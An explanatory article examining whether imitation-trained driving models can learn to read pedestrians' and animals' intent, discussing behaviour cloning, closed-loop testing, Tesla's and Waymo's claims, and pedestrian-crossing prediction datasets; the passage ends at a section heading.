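# Can driving models learn to read intent by imitating human drivers?

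## How a model learns from human driving, and how a cue can be learned without a label

Imitation learning trains a model to act as people did in recorded examples. For driving, cars with cameras record what a human driver could see and what the driver did, and a neural network learns to produce the driver's actions from the recorded view. Researchers have tried this since around 1990. End-to-end driving models use one network, trained as a whole, to turn sensor input into driving actions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that imitation is still more common in research on these models than reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward.

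Part of the appeal of learning from human driving is that nobody has to write down how to drive. Drivers do many things they could not state as rules. They slow for a child watching a ball but drive on past an adult reading a phone at the same spot. Such judgements concern intent, which here means what another road user, human or animal, is about to do or wants to do. Some developers say that a model trained on enough human driving learns to judge intent from the recordings alone. Whether that is plausible depends on what the recordings contain and what training rewards.

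### Copying the driver

One recording of what a driver could see and did is a demonstration. In the formulation that Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, give, the training data are pairs (oᵢ, aᵢ) of an observation, such as a camera image, and the driver's action. The policy, the model that turns observations into driving actions, is a function F with adjustable parameters θ. Training looks for the parameters that minimise

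Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

where the loss ℓ measures how far the policy's action lies from the driver's. This is behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. The action in their system had two parts, steering and acceleration (negative for braking), and the loss was the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration. Divided by the number of pairs, the sum becomes an average, and the average estimates the expected difference between the policy's action and the driver's in the situations that drivers get into.

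The formula has no term for pedestrians or lanes, but networks trained this way still learn to detect features of the scene. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network trained at NVIDIA with human steering as its only training signal. Its early layers learned to respond to the outline of an unpaved road, and they produced mostly noise when given a picture of a forest without a road. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) identifies the parts of an image that most affected the steering. These included lane markings, parked cars, bushes along the verge and a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the researchers knew, had never appeared in the training data. To check the method, they shifted pixels sideways in 200 images. Shifting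 the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole picture, while shifting the background changed it far less.

So a network can learn a feature without a label, but intent is harder to learn this way. Bushes and parked cars show where the road ends, which affects the correct steering angle in nearly every frame. The 2016 training set contained only frames in which the driver was keeping to a lane, and steering was the only action in it, so it did not record when a driver braked for a pedestrian. One of the 2017 pictures shows the network ignoring the line of a crosswalk, which makes sense for a network that only steers.

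### A pedestrian at the kerb

Nobody labels intent in a recording. The camera records at most a cue, an observable sign of intent such as a turned head, a step towards the kerb or a slowing gait. The model can learn to use the cue because it is trained to imitate the driver's reaction to it.

In an invented example, a pedestrian stands at the kerb in 100 scenes and crosses in 20 of them. Drivers brake at 4 m/s² in those 20 and not at all in the other 80. A policy that cannot detect the cue must brake equally in all 100 scenes, and the average, 0.8 m/s², gives the smallest mean squared error. The policy is off by 3.2 m/s² in the 20 scenes and by 0.8 m/s² in the 80, so its mean squared error is 0.2 × 3.2² + 0.8 × 0.8² = 2.56. A policy that reads the cue brakes at 4 m/s² when the pedestrian is going to cross and not at all otherwise, so its error is zero. The only training pressure to learn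 the cue comes from this difference of 2.56.

Real cues are less reliable than that. Suppose a turned head precedes 16 of the 20 crossings but also occurs in 8 of the 80 scenes where the pedestrian doesn't cross. The best policy now brakes at about 2.7 m/s² when it detects a turned head and at 0.2 otherwise, and the error falls only to about 1.46. Training still pushes the model to use the cue, but less than half as strongly as before.

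No driver in the example braked at 0.8 m/s², and braking that gently doesn't help anyone. From 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops within about 24 metres, while one that brakes at 0.8 m/s² is still travelling at about 45 km/h after that distance. Other losses lead to different failures. Under absolute error, the blind policy does best by never braking. A policy that outputs probabilities would give a 20% chance of braking, whatever the pedestrian was doing.

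The rarity of the cue also weakens the training signal. If kerb scenes make up 1 in 10,000 of the training examples, learning the cue improves the average loss by 0.000256. A policy that misses the driver's acceleration by 0.1 m/s² in ordinary traffic incurs a loss of 0.01 there, about 39 times as much. A network with spare capacity may still learn the cue, but the loss curve will look almost the same whether or not it does. Recording more driving adds kerb scenes without changing their share of the data, and how much that helps has to be tested by experiment.

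Developers can raise the share by hand. NVIDIA's team over-sampled curves because most driving is straight, and Codevilla and colleagues gave each batch equal numbers of examples for each navigation command. If a developer over-sampled kerb scenes to make them 1 in 100, the term would grow to 0.0256. But a person or another program would first have to find the kerb scenes, which requires a little labelling.

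The example also depends on the camera and the driver. Codevilla and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning assumes the observation fully explains the driver's action. Their images measured 200 by 88 pixels. If the lens takes in 90 degrees, a head twenty metres away covers about one pixel, and training cannot recover which way it is turned. The driver's habits matter just as much. A driver who slows for everybody at a kerb acts the same in the 20 scenes as in the 80, so a very cautious fleet would teach caution and nothing about intent. A driver who brakes only after the pedestrian has stepped off teaches the policy to brake for people in the road, which is useful but doesn't require reading cues. Sometimes the pedestrian crosses because the car has slowed, and the recording then shows a negotiation in which the braking came first. If another signal accompanies the braking, the policy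 can lower its loss by relying on that signal instead.

### What good drivers never demonstrate

A model can have a low average loss on recorded driving and still be unable to recover from its own mistakes, a problem known since the method began. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, described a first version that had learned from 1,200 simulated road images, not from a human driver, and that followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. He wanted to train the next version on real driving, but saw that the network would need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

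The later version did imitate people. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes a person driving the van at about 4 miles per hour for some five minutes while the network learns to reproduce the steering from a video image of 30 by 32 pixels. Depending on the road, the network learned to detect painted lines or road edges, again without labels. But a person who drives well stays in the middle of the road and so never demonstrates how to get back there. Long straight stretches would also make the network forget what it had learned about curves, because the images are so similar.

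Pomerleau created the missing experience with software that shifted each image seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering direction for each shift. The program also kept a store of 200 scenes. In every round it replaced the ten that the network already handled best, plus five picked at random so that examples of bad human steering would not accumulate. After this training ALVINN could drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

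This difficulty is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets. An imitator causes some of this shift itself, because each action affects what it observes next. A small error puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where the next error is likely to be larger, and the errors compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own driving. At ten decisions a second for ten seconds, T is 100. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would then give 0.01 expected mistakes if errors stayed independent, and up to one if they compound. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive, asks the expert for the right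 action in each situation that came up, adds the answers to the data and trains again. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T.

Theorists still disagree about how bad plain behaviour cloning has to be. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the quadratic growth is avoidable for a consistent expert if the learner uses a logarithmic loss and its class of policies includes the expert's own. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such proofs need the learner to match the expert's exact action most of the time, which is feasible for chess moves but not for continuous quantities such as steering angles and braking forces. For continuous actions, they construct systems in which the execution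 error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the systems themselves damp out disturbances. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem, and policies that commit to several actions at a time can reduce it. Driving looks closer to the continuous setting, though a worst-case construction is not a prediction of how a particular car will behave.

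Near pedestrians, a policy can drift from human driving in its timing as well as its sideways position. If it starts to brake half a second late at 50 km/h, it is seven metres further on than the drivers it copied, and perhaps nearer to a pedestrian than any of them ever came. Shifted images do not supply the missing examples. NVIDIA's method of shifting images treated the ground as flat, which distorted anything standing on it, including pedestrians. Its developers found this harmless for lane keeping. Shifted images also cannot show how a pedestrian would have responded to a car that braked late.

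### Comparing with a recording, or letting the model drive

This is why a developer's choice of test matters. An open-loop test compares the model's output with a recording, which the output can't change. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in simulation or on a road, so its actions affect what happens next. In the kerb example, the blind policy's failure would appear as 0.000256 in an open-loop average over all driving, while in a closed-loop test the car would fail to stop for 20 pedestrians.

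Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, showed how far open-loop and closed-loop scores can diverge. They built a planner whose only inputs were the centre line of the route and the recent motion of the ego vehicle (the one being driven), so it had no information about other road users. On nuPlan, a benchmark made from 1,300 hours of real driving, it got the best open-loop score, 86 out of 100, ahead of learned planners that were given the whole scene. In closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic it scored 54. A simple rule for following the car ahead, more than twenty years old, scored 77 there and only 38 open-loop. *Towards learning-based planning*, the 2024 paper on the benchmark itself, cautions that the simulated traffic obeys a similar rule, which may inflate the rule-based planner's score. The gap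 was just as wide, however, when the other vehicles repeated their recorded paths (76 against 50). Planners have improved since, but the result still shows that a policy can get the best open-loop score without being able to read anyone's intent.

Newer open-loop scores also check for collisions, lane departures and progress, and they predict closed-loop driving better. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for the same planners on both kinds of test. Distance from the recorded path had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving (−0.36 across seven planners, where a strong negative value would mean that closer imitation goes with better driving). The newer composite score correlated at 0.90 across eight planners, though that is a small sample. Its collision component alone correlated at only 0.45.

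Simulation is also limited as a test of whether a model reads intent. The nuPlan simulator describes other road users only by position, orientation and speed, so it doesn't show a pedestrian turning their head. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares test methods and notes that replayed road users do not react to the ego vehicle, while those controlled by an algorithm may behave unrealistically. Real streets have real pedestrians, but deployed cars seldom rely on imitation alone, so their good behaviour may owe little to it. Besides human driving, Guan and colleagues list training signals such as synthetic disturbances, teachers with privileged information, reinforcement learning and human ratings of plans. Some systems also use hand-written rules.

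### Three meanings of "learning intent"

The claim that a model has learned to read intent can mean at least three things.

Reading intent can mean that the model reacts correctly, so the car slows when a pedestrian is about to cross and drives on when the pedestrian is not. This is a claim about behaviour, and closed-loop tests and road records can provide evidence for or against it. A car can pass many such tests without anticipating anyone, for instance by crawling past every occupied kerb, so the scenes in which it should drive on matter as much as those in which it should slow.

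Reading intent can mean that the network represents what the other road user will do. Evidence for this has to come from inside the network, for example from a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a given fact from the network's internal activations. A network might carry this information without using it to choose an action.

It can also mean that the model shares the driver's unstated preferences, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or whether to yield to a pedestrian who has no right of way. In this sense, the intent is partly the driver's own. Foster and colleagues describe the imitator's goal as scoring about as well as the expert on a reward the imitator never observes, and they do not assume that the expert scores well. A model trained on recordings of people who speed will learn to speed, whether or not those people would defend it. A model could also predict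 a crossing perfectly and still take the gap that a considerate driver would have left.

Success in one of these senses does not establish success in the others, so each of the nine cases below is judged by the sense its evidence addresses.

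## Tesla's chickens and geese: the claim that intent is learned from fleet data

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, illustrates the claim about intent with two videos of birds. In one, a Tesla waits until the last of several chickens has crossed the road. In the other, an empty Tesla backs away from geese standing in its way and drives around them. He says nobody could have programmed these responses by hand and that they come from training on fleet data, which are recordings from many vehicles in ordinary use.

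Elluswamy presented the videos on 20 October 2025 in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk at the *Workshop on Distillation of Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* at ICCV, a large computer vision conference (Elluswamy, 2025). He showed them again in February and June 2026, in two talks both titled *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026). The software is Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which he describes as one end-to-end network that takes in camera video, speed, audio and navigation and produces the next steering and acceleration.

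### The birds, the puddle and the Chinese roads

In October Elluswamy said the car waited for the last chicken "even though there was no collision risk", because waiting was the right thing to do. In June he said it had "understood the intent of this bird". The geese video shows Smart Summon, which brings a car to its owner with nobody inside. In February he said the cue he has in mind is how the birds' legs move. In June he called the result "emerging behavior from just training on a lot of data".

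In the chicken video, the software may have predicted that the straggler would cross. Separately, it gave way even though, by his account, it could have driven on safely. Waiting in that situation is a matter of the driver's preferences, the third meaning set out earlier.

In one video, which concerns only preferences, a Tesla on a two-way road moves into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A developer could write rules against driving through puddles and into oncoming lanes, but here they conflict, and the right choice depends on the size of the puddle, the traffic and how far ahead the car can see. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. He writes that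 robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value".

Human driving data record whatever people do, though, and in June Elluswamy said that the worst human drivers "do horrible things for no good reason". His post, translated in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), says that Tesla filters its recordings for quality. So the model's values depend partly on whose driving Tesla's engineers choose to keep.

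In *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, the blogger qwagrox suggests a simpler explanation of the puddle video, that a network might just learn to steer away from any large, dark, reflective patch. Such a network would also swerve for a black plastic sheet. Elluswamy's explanation implies that the car would stay in its lane if a bend hid any oncoming traffic, but a video of a clear road can't show whether it would.

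In June he added videos from customers in China. One car backs up for sheep that want to cross, and another reverses a long way along a mountain road until an oncoming car can pass. He said Tesla had "literally zero China data" when it first shipped the software there. An outsider would need Tesla's training records to check this, and "China data" could mean recordings from Tesla's own cars or footage of any kind. He was also describing the first release, and the videos may show a later one. If he is right, the model can drive on roads quite unlike those in its recordings. That is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about intent, because a sheep about to cross probably moves much the same way in China as elsewhere.

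Elluswamy's best example of anticipation is a crash on a slippery highway. The car ahead loses control, hits the barrier and bounces back. The Tesla brakes at roughly 4 m/s² before the other car has touched the barrier, while that car is still moving out of the Tesla's path. A program that only extended the other car's current motion would have had no reason to brake. Elluswamy says the software predicted the rebound. It may only have detected that the car was sliding in an unusual way, which would justify braking whatever came next. In either case, the software anticipated an accident rather than something the other driver intended to do.

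### The argument against separate modules

Tesla used to divide driving among separate programs. A perception module found and labelled objects, a prediction module estimated where they would go, and a planning module chose a path. Elluswamy concedes that such a system is easier to debug, but he has two main objections to it.

One reason to learn from human drivers is that preferences are hard to code. A car approaching an obstacle can brake late to save time or early for comfort. Braking too early makes the car annoyingly slow, and the best moment changes with speed and situation. A developer would have to turn all this into a formula, whereas people show their preference every time they brake.

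His other objection is that information gets lost between modules. Suppose the perception module reports a bird standing still 12 metres ahead. The planning module cannot recover from that report how the bird's legs were moving or how blurred the image was. In the kerb example from the previous section, a planner that receives only the pedestrian's position is no better off than the policy that cannot detect the cue. A developer could add the legs to the report, but Elluswamy mocks this idea as a "chicken leg detector", which would need its own model of how chickens move, and presumably others for geese and sheep. In a single network, training adjusts every layer back to the camera input to reduce errors in steering and braking, so each layer can learn to keep the information that helps.

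The cameras could capture the cue. If a 5-megapixel image is about 2,600 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, it has about 29 pixels per degree. A chicken's leg 10 centimetres long then spans about 8 pixels at 20 metres and 16 at 10 metres. This is much more detail than in the 200-pixel-wide images that Codevilla and colleagues used.

But all that detail also gives the network more chances to learn the wrong thing. In wallstreetcn's translation, Elluswamy counts the input in patches of 5 by 5 pixels. Seven cameras at 36 frames a second produce about 1.5 billion patches in 30 seconds, and he puts the total at about 2 billion with the other inputs. The network has to reduce these to two numbers. He warns that it could learn to brake in response to shaking tree branches, and his remedy is to use the fleet to find rare and varied cases. So by his own account, a network that maps pixels directly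 to driving controls can use the birds' legs, but isn't guaranteed to.

### Modules can learn too

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, disputes that this is an argument against modules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov: "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." He means that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system. Error signals can pass through several modules just as they pass through the layers of one network.

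Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a system. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data, another uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes, and a decoder predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. The parts exchange lists of objects and embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose meaning the system learns in training. Embeddings could carry information about a bird's legs without anybody naming it. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov agrees with Elluswamy about hand-picked lists, and told Understanding AI that no set of variables a person could list would be enough to drive well.

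Elluswamy's argument leaves out an advantage of a module that predicts other people's movements. Such a module can learn from what a pedestrian did next, which the recording also contains, while a policy that only copies the driver learns about a crossing through the driver's braking. The module can therefore learn from pedestrians whom the driver ignored, and from recordings of a driver who brakes for everybody. Tesla can train its single network to predict pedestrians' movements as an extra task, but the network would then be learning from the pedestrians as well as from the driver.

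Something like the leg detector already exists for people. Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* (2022) explains that the company's software locates a pedestrian's joints in three dimensions and uses them to judge, among other things, whether the person plans to cross. Head direction often indicates where someone wants to go. Waymo labeled joints to train the software, so in this case developers did choose the cue.

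In *Pedestrian Crossing Action Recognition and Trajectory Prediction with 3D Human Keypoints*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) measured how much the joints help. They trained on about 2 million examples, with human labels for whether each pedestrian was crossing. A model that used the pedestrian's past path and surroundings was right 95.9% of the time. Adding the joints raised this only to 96.3%. Accuracy reached 98.0% when the researchers also trained the network on exercises in how bodies move, such as putting shuffled pieces of a movement back in order. The task was to recognise people who were already crossing, which is easier than predicting that they will cross. Still, the result is awkward for the idea that a network only needs to be given the information, because most of the gain came from extra training that made the network use the joints.

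The remaining dispute is mostly about how to check the network's driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can reject it. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai gives the reason in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Elluswamy replies that Tesla's network can also output objects, road edges, a 3D model of the scene and explanations in words, which engineers use for debugging. He showed the 3D models and an explanation of a road closure, but no such output for the birds. A forecast of the last chicken's path would have been useful evidence that the network represents what the bird is about to do.

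Elluswamy has a good argument against hand-written descriptions of the world, and Waymo largely accepts it. It doesn't follow that a single network reads intent better than modules trained together. To find out, somebody would have to compare the two designs on the same animals or pedestrians.

### How much two videos can prove

Suppose the bird videos were two random trials and the car succeeded in both. A car that handles birds correctly only 22% of the time would still pass both trials about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05), so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 22%. Raising that bound to 90% would take 29 successes in a row, and raising it to 99% would take 299.

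Even the 22% is too generous, because the trials were not random. Near the end of the talk, Elluswamy acknowledged, "I showed a lot of success cases." In June he said that the software ran on 1.3 million vehicles. If the fleet met birds 1,000 times and handled only 2% of the encounters well, Tesla would still have about 20 good videos to choose from. The videos prove that the software can behave this way, but they don't establish a useful lower limit on how often it does.

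The chicken and goose examples also don't show why the cars behaved as they did. The software may stop for any obstacle near its path and leave a wide margin. It would then wait for the last chicken regardless of what the bird was about to do, even with no risk of a collision. Stopping for obstacles doesn't explain why the other car drove around the geese, but a timeout would. A car that waits for a fixed time and then looks for another route would stay stopped while the chickens cleared the road, but would drive around geese that didn't move in time.

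A third possibility is that the software extends each bird's current motion into the future. The chickens were walking and the geese were standing, so speed and direction alone would separate the two groups. This kind of prediction is often accurate, but it would fail for a bird that pauses at the edge of the road before crossing. According to Elluswamy, the straggler was taking its time. If it stood still for a while and the car still waited, that would count against simple extrapolation, though the car could still have been keeping a wide margin.

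The two scenes differ in too many other ways to settle this. The birds are chickens in one and geese in the other. One car is supervised on a road, while the other is empty and using Smart Summon. Tesla may also have set different limits on how the two features manoeuvre.

### The same birds in the same places

A better test would keep the birds, their positions, the road and the software the same and change only posture and motion. A goose at the edge of the lane could be walking into the road, or standing with its body towards the road and one foot raised, or resting and facing away. The experimenters would leave the car the same room to go around in each version. They would also run the test with chickens, in case the network has learned that chickens cross and geese don't. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

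| How the car decides | Bird walking into the road | Bird paused, about to cross | Bird resting at the same spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for any nearby obstacle | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Waits for a fixed time, then reroutes | Waits until the road clears or time runs out | Reroutes when time runs out | Reroutes after the same delay |
| Extends current motion | Waits | Goes around at once | Goes around at once |
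| Uses posture as a cue to intent | Waits | Waits | Goes around at once |

The comparison between the paused bird and the resting bird matters most, because neither bird is moving. Real birds can't be made to hold a pose, but lifelike replicas on a closed track would work, and simulation might too. Tesla already edits recorded scenes so that one vehicle cuts across the road while everything else stays the same, and it could try changing only a goose in the same way.

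Such a test could show that posture matters with as few as ten matched pairs. If the software ignored posture, the car would be equally likely to wait longer for either bird in a pair, so the chance of it waiting longer for the paused bird in all ten would be about 1 in 1,000. Showing that the car responds correctly 99% of the time would take hundreds of trials. In either case, the experimenters would have to choose the scenes beforehand and publish all the results, including the failures.

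### Replaying old failures in a learned simulator

Tesla's simulator is a neural network. The driving policy takes in video and produces an action. The simulator takes in past video and an action and produces the next frames for all eight cameras. Elluswamy points out that the simulator's training data are easy to collect, because even bad driving shows what happens after a given action. Tesla connects the two networks to run a closed-loop test, in which the policy's steering changes the generated video and the new video affects the policy's next action.

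Engineers use the simulator to replay old failures with newer software. In one case, a Tesla had driven too close to someone walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. In the replay, the newer network gives the pedestrian more room. This is a sensible way to check a fix, but a policy that gave every pedestrian more room would also pass this test.

The generated scenes may also lose the cues. In February Elluswamy said that a stop sign was missing from the replay, but that this didn't matter because the pedestrian and the dog were there. He was probably right about that test, but a simulator that can drop a stop sign could easily blur a turned head or a bird's raised foot, and the policy would then fail or succeed for reasons unrelated to the street. He also says that engineers can verify the two networks independently because Tesla trains them differently. But both networks learn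 from the same recordings, so a kind of behaviour missing from the recordings is likely to be missing from both.

In October, Elluswamy warned that a developer who simply trains on ever more human driving may get amazing open-loop results but a car that drives badly. Dauner and colleagues found the same mismatch on nuPlan. Elluswamy proposes adding closed-loop reinforcement learning in the simulator, where the car can practise avoiding collisions for long stretches. In February, he described the correct action as the one that "the human took or whatever optimized the reward".

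That last phrase leaves it unclear how the car learned to treat the birds as it does. A reward for avoiding collisions could teach a car to wait for chickens even if no driver in the recordings had done so, and a reward for making progress could teach it to go around geese. To show that the behavior came from imitation, Tesla would have to run the bird test on a version trained only on human driving and compare it with the version it ships.

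## Pedestrians at the kerb: how well people and models predict a crossing

A driving model can learn to read pedestrians' intent only if that intent is visible from the car. How well people predict crossings gives a rough idea of how much is visible. In *Pedestrians at the kerb*, Schmidt and Färber (2009) hid parts of the scene to test which cues people need to predict a crossing.

### What people need to see

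Schmidt and Färber showed people videos of ordinary traffic and asked whether the pedestrian was about to cross. They used the unaltered videos and four altered versions, which hid the traffic, the feet, the heads, or everything except the pedestrian's position, according to *ADAS Behavior Prediction*, a web page from Färber's institute at Universität der Bundeswehr München. People made more errors only when they could see nothing but the position. So people need more than a pedestrian's path to judge whether they will cross, but they can do without seeing the feet or the head.

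This is a little surprising, because people say they rely on the head. In an earlier study, Schmidt asked observers which cues they used. Head movements accounted for 28% of their comments, the way the pedestrian was moving for 24%, and the legs and feet for 10%, according to Theisen, Bergen and colleagues (2025) in *Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed*. The most likely explanation is that the cues overlap. Someone who turns to look for traffic often turns the shoulders too and walks more slowly, so an observer who can't see the head still has enough information to predict a crossing. A network could also predict most pedestrians' behaviour correctly without learning to use the head, but it would then make mistakes when the head was the only clue.

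The cues don't all appear at the same time, though. Theisen and colleagues had 36 people walk on an omnidirectional treadmill while wearing virtual-reality headsets. Each person came to 40 roads, 36 of them with an approaching car that didn't react to pedestrians. The researchers compared how well head turning and walking speed predicted whether the person would cross ahead of the car. Each measure's score was the chance that its value was higher in a randomly chosen crossing than in a randomly chosen wait, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Over the first three seconds in which the car could be visible, head turning scored 0.71 and walking speed 0.64. Two or three seconds later, around the time people crossed the kerb, head turning scored 0.77 and walking speed 0.99.

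A car needs the early information because gentle braking may be too late by the time walking speed predicts a crossing almost perfectly. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 35 metres in the two and a half seconds before the pedestrian steps off, and it needs 24 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², as in the kerb example.

People who were going to cross looked at the car and then quickly checked the other direction, while those who were going to wait mostly kept watching the car. A single picture of a face turned towards the car is therefore poor evidence of whether the person will cross. The experiment may have understated the usefulness of walking speed, because stopping on the treadmill took about twice as long as it does in a street. The early advantage of the head cue was also no longer statistically significant with some ways of smoothing the data.

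Intent also depends on the approaching car. In their other experiment, Schmidt and Färber had people choose, on a signal, whether to cross in front of a car or behind it. People based the choice on the car's distance rather than its arrival time. A car 30 metres away arrives in 3.6 seconds at 30 km/h but in 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h, so judging by distance leads people to take bigger risks with faster cars. A policy that drives faster than the drivers it learned from would encounter more of these misjudgements than its training recordings contain.

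### Wanting to cross and crossing

Most research on predicting crossings with computer models uses two video datasets from the same group of researchers. JAAD (Joint Attention for Autonomous Driving) has 346 short dashboard-camera clips filmed in several countries and in varied weather. Its behavioural labels cover 686 pedestrians, 495 of whom cross. Another 2,100 pedestrians are farther from the road and don't cross.

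For the newer dataset, *PIE* (Pedestrian Intention Estimation), Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) recorded more than six hours of driving in downtown Toronto, by day and in dry weather, and logged the car's speed. The camera's image was 1,920 pixels wide and covered 157 degrees, so a head 20 metres away was about 7 pixels wide.

Video doesn't directly show what a pedestrian wants, so Rasouli and colleagues asked other people to judge it. They cut a clip of about three seconds for each of 1,842 pedestrians. If the car was moving, the clip stopped 1.5 to 3 seconds before the decisive moment. A red arrow marked the pedestrian, and viewers answered "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale from a definite no to a definite yes. Five people in a laboratory rated every clip, and online participants added ten more ratings per clip, for a total of 27,630 ratings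 from more than 700 people.

When five or ten ratings were averaged, the intraclass correlation was 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The standard formula for averaged ratings (Spearman–Brown) puts the reliability of a single rating at about 0.87 in the laboratory and only 0.57 online. The single-rating figures are more relevant to a driver, who judges alone, although a driver on the spot sees more than somebody watching a short clip at home. The pedestrians who confused the raters most included people at the kerb with a phone or a companion, and people near a bus stop next to a crossing.

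The raters thought 1,410 pedestrians wanted to cross. Of these, 512 crossed in front of the car and 898 didn't. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024) points out that the raters were asked whether a pedestrian wanted to cross the street, not necessarily in front of that car, and that their answers are estimates of intention rather than ground truth. A pedestrian who wants to cross may also wait for traffic to clear.

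Rasouli and colleagues found only two people who crossed after the raters had judged that they did not intend to. That is an excellent record, but it is easier to achieve when raters answer yes about three quarters of the time. A car that braked for everyone the raters thought wanted to cross would have braked for 1,410 people, 64% of whom would not have crossed in front of it.

Rasouli and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the raters' judgements, and it was right 79% of the time. Always answering yes would be right for 77% of the pedestrians in the whole dataset, so the model may have learned less than its score suggests, although that share could differ in the test portion.

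Other researchers have tried to put more information into the labels. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) expands the datasets' two original motion labels, "standing" and "walking", to seven. A person who is "waiting" may look as still as one who is "standing". *PSI* (2021) describes a dataset in which 74 annotators judged intent frame by frame. The dataset keeps each annotator's answers instead of only an average, so a model can learn that some pedestrians' intent is ambiguous. Most annotators agreed in most situations.

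### High accuracy with many missed crossings

Predictions of what a pedestrian will do are easier to score than predictions of what they want, because the video shows what they did. For years, though, researchers could not compare their results because everyone used a different test. Some tests included frames in which the pedestrian was already crossing, which made the models look better. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021) set a common test on the JAAD and PIE datasets. A model sees 16 frames, about half a second of video, and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross. The clip ends one to two seconds before the pedestrian starts to cross, or before they are last visible if they never cross.

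C3D, a network that processes a short stack of images together, was right about 77% of the PIE samples. It found 44% of the crossings, a figure called recall. Of its predictions that somebody would cross, 63% were correct, which is its precision. These three numbers fit a test in which about 28% of pedestrians cross, as they do in PIE as a whole. A confusion matrix counts the right and wrong predictions of each kind. The table gives the counts for 1,000 pedestrians, reconstructed from the published figures, for C3D and two comparisons:

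| Model | Crossings found | Crossings missed | False alarms | Correct predictions of no crossing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 123 | 157 | 72 | 648 | 77% |
| I3D with optical flow | 252 | 28 | 168 | 552 | 80% |
| Always predicts no crossing | 0 | 280 | 0 | 720 | 72% |

C3D misses more crossings than it finds, but its accuracy is still respectable because most pedestrians don't cross and it classifies nine tenths of those correctly. A program that never predicted a crossing would score only five points lower. This version of I3D, a related network, uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture is moving. It is only slightly more accurate than C3D (the published figure is 81%; the table differs because of rounding). However, it misses 28 crossings instead of 157, though it also raises 96 more false alarms. I3D is clearly the better of the two for a car, because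 a missed crossing can kill somebody, while a false alarm usually delays the car by a few seconds.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary driving, where far fewer than 28% of the pedestrians in view step into the road. If 10 in 1,000 did and I3D's error rates stayed the same, it would find 9 of them and raise 231 false alarms. The real number of false alarms would be lower, because many of the other 990 would be nowhere near the road and easy to dismiss. Still, a model that is useful where crossings are common can raise too many false alarms to be usable where they are rare, even with the same error rates.

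Training on more of these easy cases can lead to missed crossings. Kotseruba and colleagues compared three of the better models when trained with and without JAAD's 2,100 distant pedestrians. Adding them raised the share of crossings that all three models missed from 3% to 10%. The share that all three predicted correctly fell from 69% to 40%, even though the researchers had weighted the training to make up for the imbalance. The same imbalance is more extreme in recordings of everyday driving.

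Kotseruba and colleagues also looked for what made some pedestrians hard to predict, and found little. Easy and hard cases were similar in how far the person stood from the kerb, which direction they faced and whether they were watching the traffic. If the models had depended heavily on seeing people look at traffic, those who didn't look should have been harder to predict.

### Results since 2021

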